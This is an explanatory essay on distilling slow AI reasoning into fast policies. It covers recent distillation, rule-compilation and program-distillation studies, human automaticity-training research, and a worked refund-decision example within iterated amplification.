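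A related experiment shows that such training can carry over unevenly. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) let a frozen copy of a model reason in full and recorded its probabilities for the answer. They then trained the model to match those probabilities when given only the first part of that reasoning, cut off at a random point. At test time, the model writes its own reasoning up to a fixed limit and then has to answer.

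Here are the accuracies of Qwen3-4B before and after training on GSM8K:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26% → 64% | 21% → 27% | 26% → 25% |
| 256 | 55% → 86% | 26% → 39% | 44% → 44% |
| 512 | 83% → 92% | 45% → 59% | 60% → 61% |
| 8,192 | 95% → 94% | 91% → 86% | 85% → 83% |

With a limit of 128 tokens, the student solved more than twice as many word problems as before. It also improved on MATH500, a set of competition problems, as long as the limit was tight. It hardly improved on Countdown, a puzzle that requires search. Silvestri and Cetin conclude that their method teaches a general ability to answer from partial reasoning, but the Countdown results don't support this. The ability seems to extend to other mathematics problems but not to Countdown.

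Training on Countdown itself raised accuracy with 128 tokens from 26% to 35%. So the puzzle has some regularities that a model can learn, but they differ from those in word problems.

The teacher worked everything out from the problem, so the missing part of its reasoning contained no outside facts. Any difficulty must therefore come from computation or learning. In word problems, the same few kinds of calculation keep recurring, and a student can learn to do them quickly. In Countdown, the next puzzle usually needs a different combination of operations, and the solver finds it by trying several.

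On Dolci Math, the hardest dataset, training raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points under tight token limits and lowered it from 34% to 24% when the model had 8,192 tokens. The teacher solved only about a third of such problems with full reasoning, so most of the answers the student learned to reproduce were probably wrong. Models trained this way also tend to stop reasoning sooner, which would lower accuracy most on hard problems.

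### Rules compiled from past episodes

The studies described so far trained the reasoning into the student's weights. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, leaves the weights unchanged and puts lessons from past work into the prompt. The researchers collected records of a model working on 35 to 50 training tasks in each of four domains. A coding agent, Claude Code, analyzed the records, counted the common failures and wrote 40 to 130 lines of rules, which the researchers call a skill. This cost between \$1.28 and \$2.44 per domain. The researchers then added the rules to the prompt of the same model with its reasoning switched off.

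The table gives success rates on new tasks:

| Domain | GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | With rules | With reasoning | Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | With rules | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 56.7% | 78.7% | 71.3% | 82.7% | 98.0% | 77.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 56.0% | 61.3% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Telecom support | 19.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
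| Retail support | 32.5% | 40.8% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 63.3% |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the rules recovered 55% of the advantage of reasoning in telecom, 68% in spreadsheets, and more than 100% in the other two domains. The result in retail, one of those two, is less impressive than it sounds, because reasoning had an advantage of only 2.5 points there, or one task out of 40.

In one household task, the model without rules was asked to put a cool tomato in the microwave. It put in a tomato it had never cooled, typed "look" twenty times and ran out of steps. One of the rules is that "cool" in a task means an action to perform with the fridge. Among tasks that needed such a step, the model skipped it in 35.9% without the rules and 11.5% with them. In retail support, the model kept trying to look up customers by an email address it had made up, which caused 17 of the 18 tool errors in the records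 that the agent analyzed.

One written rule can fix both mistakes because they have the same remedy in every episode. A model that reasons has to rediscover the remedy each time and sometimes fails.

Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps in telecom and spreadsheets to work that is specific to each task. A telecom problem may depend on the customer's line, their plan, and the setting they just changed. All of these facts come up in the conversation or can be looked up, and once a model has them, the right action is consistent. But a fixed set of rules can't work through a long chain of dependencies among them in advance, which suggests that the gaps come from the computation required rather than from inconsistency.

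But the evidence for this explanation is uneven. The spreadsheet gap of 5.3 points is fewer than three tasks out of 50. A second set of spreadsheet rules, for which the coding agent had also seen records of the model's reasoning, scored 10 points lower than the first. Since two sets of rules can differ that much, a somewhat better set might have closed the gap. The telecom gap is larger, at nearly 12 points, but Qwen3.6-27B did the same telecom tasks just as well with rules as with reasoning, so not every model needs written reasoning to handle the dependencies.

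Qwen's other results are mixed. At household tasks and spreadsheets, it did worse with reasoning than without it, and best with the rules. In retail, the rules lowered its success rate by 4 points. The researchers suggest that extra rules may constrain an already competent model.

This is distillation only in a loose sense, since the model has to read the rules in every episode, just as a person who works from a checklist has not automated the task. But the results show how much of the reasoning consisted of working out the same procedure again and again. The records behind the rules in the table contained no reasoning, so the rules came from the coding agent's slow analysis of many failures, not from the model's own deliberation on single tasks.

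### Reasoning compiled into programs

A developer can also drop the network once the reasoning is done. In Zheng, Ren and He (2026), *Program Distillation*, a language model writes a small program to control a simulated system, such as a cart that has to keep a pole upright or a body that has to walk. The model tests the program, reads the results, revises it and keeps the best version. That version then runs on an ordinary processor without the model.

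Zheng and colleagues tried this on 27 standard control tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. The starting programs averaged 0.204, and the best programs, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, averaged 0.728. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that trains a small network by trial and error, scored 0.656. Two ready-made models that choose each action in one pass scored 0.239 and 0.192, but they had not been trained on these tasks, so their scores do not measure what a trained fast policy could do. Writing the programs took 23 hours, while PPO training took 5.

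Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge came from the model that proposed the programs. They kept GLM-5.3 in charge of the experiments and had other models make the proposals. The average score was 0.705 with a strong proposer, and 0.642 and 0.646 with two weaker ones, so some of the knowledge does seem to come from the proposer. Unlike the smooth curves of human practice, the improvement was abrupt, with an average of 69% of the total gain coming with the first successful revision.

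Their analysis also covers the case in which the teacher is the better decision-maker but too slow. If $C$ is how well a system would do with unlimited time and $\Lambda$ is what it loses through delay, the teacher $T$ has the following advantage over the student $S$:

$$J(T) - J(S) = [C(T) - C(S)] - [\Lambda(T) - \Lambda(S)]$$

Suppose the teacher would score 0.90 with unlimited time but loses 0.30 because the pole keeps falling while it computes its action. A program that would score 0.75 but loses only 0.01 to delay then scores 0.74, compared with the teacher's 0.60.

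These tasks favor distillation. The program receives the position and speed of whatever it controls, and those largely determine a good action. Even in blackjack, where the outcome is partly luck, the best move depends only on the cards in view. A program can also repeat a calculation as often as necessary, so it doesn't have a transformer's depth limit. The programs did better when choosing among a few distinct actions (0.864) than when setting continuous forces (0.633). Perhaps coordinating many joints takes finely tuned numbers that a model can't easily work out in words.

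### Single decisions and long tasks

Models that decide in one pass, however they were trained, are now common enough to compare on a large scale. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on the same roughly 85,000 questions, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a patch fixes a bug. Excluding questions about an agent's next action, the two best one-pass models answered 73.0% and 72.6% correctly. GPT-6 Luna, a fast language model that writes its answer, got 71.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons first, got 81.1% at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model.

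The one-pass models came closest to the best language models in sorting, ranking, retrieval and dialogue, and they lagged in knowledge and forecasting. Forecasting is the most irregular of these tasks, because the description of a situation does not determine what will happen next. That limits slow models too, so if they still forecast better, they must extract more information from the description or have more stored knowledge. A model can't retrieve a fact it never stored, however many steps it takes, so failures on knowledge questions have little to do with irregularity or depth.

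Long tasks produced much larger differences. In 138 simulated environments, including web shopping, coding and driving, the most successful model, Gemma-4-31B, completed 32.9% of its long tasks, and none of the four small one-pass models completed more than 3.1%. Gemma-4-31B also chose each action in a single pass, with its reasoning switched off. The comparison therefore shows that some fast policies are much better than others over many steps, not that long tasks need deliberation.

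Errors compound over such a sequence. Three of the models chose the right action in 67.8% of single-step tests. If a task took ten such steps and allowed no mistakes, they would complete it about 2% of the time, since $0.678^{10} \approx 0.02$. This is only an illustration, because real tasks often allow a model to recover, but it shows how a policy that looks nearly adequate on single decisions can fail at almost every full task. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) also reports that, with images, video and audio, accuracy on single decisions did not predict how far a model got in a game.

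*S1Arena-MM* also compares one-pass models with the general models that developers trained them from. On video, the training improved the quality of the probabilities in 10 of 12 cases, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. The training mainly improved the models' confidence estimates, which is the most that training on irregular answers should achieve, but this doesn't prove that irregularity was the obstacle here.

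### Reasoning without written steps

Models are also becoming able to do more in one pass, without writing out steps, for reasons unrelated to distillation. In Deng and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K, Llama-2-70B answered about 8% of the problems correctly without written steps, while GPT-4 answered 44%, even though it had not been trained by removing its steps one by one.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without a chain of thought largely to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity, which is $2^L$ when the average loss is $L$ bits per token. A model with a loss of 2 bits is therefore as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity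 reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also help. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability.

The correlation alone does not show why the better models do better. They may have memorized more intermediate results, found shallower ways to compute the same answers, or been built with more layers. Some architectures can also take more steps in sequence without more parameters. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way.

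Failures of depth and of learning should therefore become rarer as models improve, and some that researchers reported in 2024 probably no longer occur. Better models won't fix failures caused by missing context, because a network can't work out today's train fares, or which of two cities puts cost ahead of service, if the question leaves that information out.

Developers read chains of thought partly as a safety check on what a model is doing, and OpenAI expects this to become harder as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Written steps are already an imperfect record. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models often reached the right answer to grade-school problems through invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems, though the set-up gave them no reason to hide anything.

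## Deciding which parts of an amplified deliberation to distill

A single amplified deliberation usually contains several kinds of reasoning, and only some of them can be distilled into good fast policies. Trainers of air traffic controllers and military operators face a similar problem, because hardly any job is consistent throughout. They break the job into components, drill the consistent ones until they become automatic, and have trainees do the rest with deliberate attention.

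### How trainers find the consistent parts of a job

*An Overview of Automaticity and Implications for Training the Thinking Process* (Holt and Rainey, 2002), a review for the US Army, describes a method for this called CAPTAM (Controlled and Automatic Processing Task Analytic Methodology). Analysts watch and interview people with different amounts of experience. They look for parts of the job that novices find hard and experts don't, and for parts where stress or time pressure hurts novices but not experts. Experts have probably automated those parts. Analysts need to interview novices too, because experts often can't describe steps that have become automatic.

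The analysts then look for whatever stays constant. This may be a fixed response to a stimulus, a category, a rule, or a response that holds in one context or for one goal. For example, the rule of using every available asset stays the same even though a commander's situation constantly changes.

Schneider analyzed in detail the job of guiding two aircraft to a meeting point for refueling in flight. Recognizing the angle between their paths can become automatic, but keeping it in mind while working out the turns cannot. Choosing a meeting point is harder to classify. Two aircraft approaching at 30 degrees can meet in about 100 ways, so a trainer who demonstrates one solution at a time may give different answers to the same problem. Schneider proposed showing trainees the whole set of solutions, because the angle and the aircraft's relative positions fully determine that set. A trainer can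 thus sometimes make a component consistent by changing what trainees are asked to learn.

Separate practice also allows more repetition. A real rendezvous takes about 20 minutes, so an eight-hour day has time for 24. A ten-second simulation would allow 2,880. But Schneider had not yet tested this program and described its training times as speculative.

### Whether training the parts improves the whole

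Fisk and colleagues (1991) compared practicing a task in parts with practicing the whole task. Eighteen people learned to detect words from six categories, practicing two, three or all six categories at a time. After 12 sessions, the three groups did about equally well on the full task. Thirty days later, the scores of the two groups that had practiced in parts had gone from 68% to 69% and from 66% to 70%, while the score of the group that had practiced all six categories together had fallen from 74% to 71%. Fisk and colleagues see this as an advantage for practice in parts, but those two groups had only reached about the same score as the third.

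A year later, Fisk and colleagues used a more complex task in which people chose the best of 27 drivers for a delivery. Some practiced the whole task, and others first memorized the facts it required. Those who memorized the facts knowing how they would use them did nearly as well as those who practiced the whole task. Those who knew only that the facts would help with something more complex did worst, and the ranking was the same after 60 days. The benefit of practicing parts therefore seems to depend on knowing how the parts fit together. The 1991 report also recommends whole-task practice when people have to coordinate the parts in time, as when each hand taps a different rhythm.

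Drilling one part of a task may also help with another. In *Effects of Automatic Detection on Dynamic Decision Making*, Gonzalez and Thomas (2008) had seven people search a simulated radar screen for targets. When they found one, they read four sensors and decided whether to ignore it, use guns or fire a missile. Under the heaviest load, they made the right decision 76% of the time when the search had a consistent mapping and 53% when it had a varied one. Counting tones at the same time made decisions worse only with the varied mapping. Gonzalez and Thomas conclude that automatic search left people both more time and more attention for deciding.

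That conclusion may be too strong, because people can decide only about targets they have found. They found 99% of the targets with the consistent mapping and 75% with the varied one. If missed targets counted as wrong decisions, people decided correctly on about 77% and 71% of the targets they found, and most of the benefit came from better detection. The decision part was also partly consistent, because the rule for interpreting the sensor readings never changed, even though the readings were random.

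The Army also hoped to automate habits of thought, such as considering the terrain or imagining what a thinking enemy would do. Officers know to do these things but may forget under pressure. Holt and Rainey conclude that CAPTAM needs more testing on complex cognitive work. They also warn that practice alone makes performance automatic but not expert, so trainees have to practice doing the task well. Distillation carries the same risk, since a student can copy a consistent teacher's mistakes.

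### Sorting the parts of a refund decision

Suppose an online shop revises its refund rules every month and uses an amplified system to decide whether it owes customers refunds. As in iterated amplification, a person H breaks each case into subquestions, and copies of a model X answer them. One customer bought headphones on 26 February, received them on 3 March and sent them back on 29 March, saying they had never worked. The warehouse reports water damage, and the shop gives no refund if the customer caused it. The rules in force on the day of purchase apply. February's rules allow returns for 30 days after delivery, and March's allow 21.

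The shop could train X on whole cases, pairing each customer's message with the final decision. If the messages left out the purchase date, identical messages would have different answers. If the return window were 30 days for nine months and 21 days for three, with the same number of training cases from each month, 75% of returns made 26 days after purchase would be in time. If X always accepted these returns, it would be wrong a quarter of the time. Including the purchase date would let X learn which rules applied in each past month, but it still couldn't know next month's rules.

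The shop can instead ask two questions about each part of the decision. Does the fast policy's input determine the answer? And can the fast policy compute the answer without written steps? Together they give four cases:

| | It can compute the answer without written steps | It needs written steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Its input determines the answer** | Distill | Keep the steps or write a program |
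| **Its input does not determine the answer** | Supply the missing input, then distill | Keep deliberating |

This table is an inference from the mathematics of training and from distillation experiments, and researchers have not tested it as a procedure on iterated amplification. The advice in the last cell also depends on whether the missing information exists. If the shop can find it, the part belongs in the cell above.

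**Reading the request.** X has to pick out the order number, the item and the complaint. The shop can distill this part because these details are in the message and finding them takes little computation. The training data should include messages with no order number, with the answer "not stated". Otherwise, the student may learn to make one up.

**Finding the rules in force.** The message does not contain the rules, so a program should look them up by purchase date and add them to the input. A fast policy can then read off the number of days allowed for a return. The alternative is to train the rules into the model. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) does this because long rulebooks take a lot of computation to process with every request. It sorts rules into factual, behavioral and conditional types and generates training data suited to each. Before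 training a rule into the model, the shop would have to consider how long the rule will last. The length of the return period is a simple fact, but it may be out of date in a month, while a habit like asking for the order number first could last for years.

**Calculating dates.** February's rules give the customer until 2 April, so the return is in time. Under March's rules, the deadline would have been 24 March. Current models can do a sum like this in one pass. But if the shop extended the deadline by a day for every public holiday before it, an extension could bring another holiday into the period, so each result would affect the next step. A short program can do this calculation exactly with very little compute, so there is little reason to distill this part even if a model could learn it.

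**Weighing conflicting statements.** The customer blames a fault, and the warehouse blames water. A photo taken on delivery might resolve this, so the system should ask for one. Without a photo, two careful reviewers could disagree, like the transit planners, so the system should keep deliberating and pass close cases to a person. The shop could instead adopt a rule, such as believing the customer whenever there is no photo. That would make the answers consistent, much as Schneider made the refueling problem consistent by changing the question, but it wouldn't show that the rule is fair.

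**Choosing the next subquestion.** Some direct evidence exists for this part. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024) separated breaking a problem down from solving it, and found that breaking it down was easier to distill into a smaller model and carried over better to new tasks. The proposed reason is that breaking problems down takes general strategies, while solving them takes a lot of knowledge. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) trained the open model Code-LLaMA on GPT-4's breakdowns of programming solutions. The trained model's breakdowns were more useful to people and AI systems checking the solutions than the ordinary breakdowns of GPT-4 or the original Code-LLaMA.

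Neither result fully covers what H does. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, the model breaks the problem down before solving begins, while H chooses each subquestion in light of the answers so far, so the student needs those answers in its input. H may also have several equally good choices, such as checking the purchase date or the warehouse report first. Disagreement between teachers is then harmless, and the developer can accept either choice or fix an order. Unusual requests still need slow thinking, because a system that fails to ask the crucial question may never detect the omission.

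**Combining the answers.** The shop owes a refund if the return is in time, the item is eligible and the customer did not damage it. These three yes-or-no answers determine the result, so a program or a fast policy can combine them. If the monthly revisions can change these conditions, this step also needs the current version in its input. If X answers that the customer probably caused the damage, the shop has to decide how high that probability must be to refuse the refund.

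The shop should also test the whole system, as the driver experiment suggests. If each of the six parts is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all six will be right in only 89% of cases. The training examples for each part should come from complete refund cases, so that X trains on the subquestions in the form H uses.

### Testing the sorting

An amplified system can record its subquestions and everything it looks up, so developers do not have to reconstruct these from interviews the way trainers of people do. Any fact the system looked up may be an input the fast policy will lack. Three tests can then show where each part of the deliberation belongs in the table.

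The simplest test is to run the teacher several times on the same subquestion with the same information, which exposes noise and unsettled questions. But agreement can be misleading, because a teacher that departs from its usual answer in a quarter of its runs will still give that answer ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so developers should repeat the test on many requests.

Developers can also keep the request the same and change one piece of context at a time. Replacing February's rules with March's changes the headphone return from "in time" to "late", so the fast policy's input must include which rules apply. The same change makes no difference to a return after ten days. Testing only early returns would wrongly suggest that the rules don't matter, so developers need cases close to the deadline. Changing one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter only in combination. A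 public holiday, for example, affects the decision only if it falls before the deadline and the return is a little late.

The last test compares fast and slow answers on new cases. The shop could train on the rules from January to April and test on May's to see whether the fast policy uses the rules it receives or has memorized old ones. If the answers disagree, the developer can add the suspected missing fact to the fast policy's input. If that removes the disagreement, the input was incomplete. The developer can also let the fast policy write out its steps. If that removes the disagreement, the policy could not do the computation in one pass, though better training might still fix that, as it did for multiplication.

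### When a mapping changes between rounds

Iterated amplification makes it harder to keep a mapping consistent, because every round lets the system handle new kinds of questions. Suppose that in the early rounds, the refund system handles only customers who bought something for themselves. The answer to "When does the return period begin?" is always the delivery date, and X learns it. The shop then adds gifts, for which the period begins when the recipient gets the item. The same subquestion now has two answers, although nobody has changed the original rule. H can make the mapping consistent again by specifying in the subquestion that the item is a gift.

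If H doesn't notice the problem, comparing fast and slow answers may not reveal it either. Copies of X answer H's subquestions in the loop, so the slow system would use the same outdated answer as the fast one. The two would agree, and the next round would train X on the mistake again. For testing, something other than the fast policy therefore needs to answer at least some subquestions, such as a person or a slower model that reads the rules afresh. This danger is an inference from how the loop works, and experiments have not shown it.

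Parts can also become easier to distill. As X improves, a noisy part may become reliable, and a calculation that used to need written steps may fit into one pass. So the developer has to sort the parts again after each round.

### When the fast policy does not notice

People can misjudge how much a changed mapping will affect them, as Shiffrin and Schneider's participants did before the swap. Fisk and colleagues say the persistence of well-learned habits is both good and bad for real operations, though their participants at least slowed down when they met exceptions.

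A network will not necessarily do the same. Its confidence comes largely from its training data, so it may be most confident about a rule that had never changed before this month. If the shop has trained a 30-day return period into X, nothing in an ordinary customer's message will reveal that the period is now 21 days.

A simple safeguard is to label each fast policy with the version of the rules it learned. A program can compare the label with the version that applies to each purchase and send the case to the slow system if the two differ. This prevents mistakes as soon as new rules take effect, but only if someone records the change. It would not help, for example, if a courier began marking parcels as delivered when they reached a pickup point.

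Random checks can find unrecorded changes. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and also sends 2% of them to the slow system. If a change makes the fast policy wrong on a tenth of requests, the 20 checks have an 88% chance of including at least one error on the first day. But the fast policy will have made about 100 mistakes by the end of that day. The shop should check more cases when mistakes are serious or hard to reverse.

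Cases should also go back to deliberation when a necessary fact is missing or when a request is unlike those in the training data. When the rules change, the slow system can handle the affected parts and produce new training examples. Whether to distill again depends on how long the new rules will last. If retraining and testing cost $2,000 and each fast answer saves ten cents, the shop needs 20,000 requests to recover the cost. If the rules change monthly, distilling again is worthwhile at 1,000 requests a day, because the shop recovers the cost in 20 days. At 200 a day, that takes 100 days, so the shop should look up the rules instead.

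### Whether a capable model needs this sorting

One could object that all this makes up for the weaknesses of current models. A more capable model could take in the customer's message, the warehouse report and every version of the rules, and decide for itself when to write out its reasoning. Networks can already handle a varied mapping if the changing context is in their input, and newer models can do more without written steps. The human evidence also partly supports the objection, because practicing a task in parts has often worked no better than practicing the whole task.

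The objection is weaker where information is missing, but strong where the obstacle is computation. A table a developer drew up in 2024 would probably send too many parts to slow reasoning today, and a current model may be able to make most ordinary refund decisions in one pass.

A capable model could look up the current rules, but it would first have to recognize that it needed them. A missing order number is easy to notice in a customer's message, but a change in the rules is harder to notice because the message can still appear complete. If the model reliably looks up the rules anyway, the shop doesn't have to answer the first of the two questions for it. The shop can check whether it does by testing it on a month of rules it has never seen.

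For some tasks, sorting isn't worth the trouble even with today's models. A shop that gets ten refund requests a week can run the slow system on all of them.
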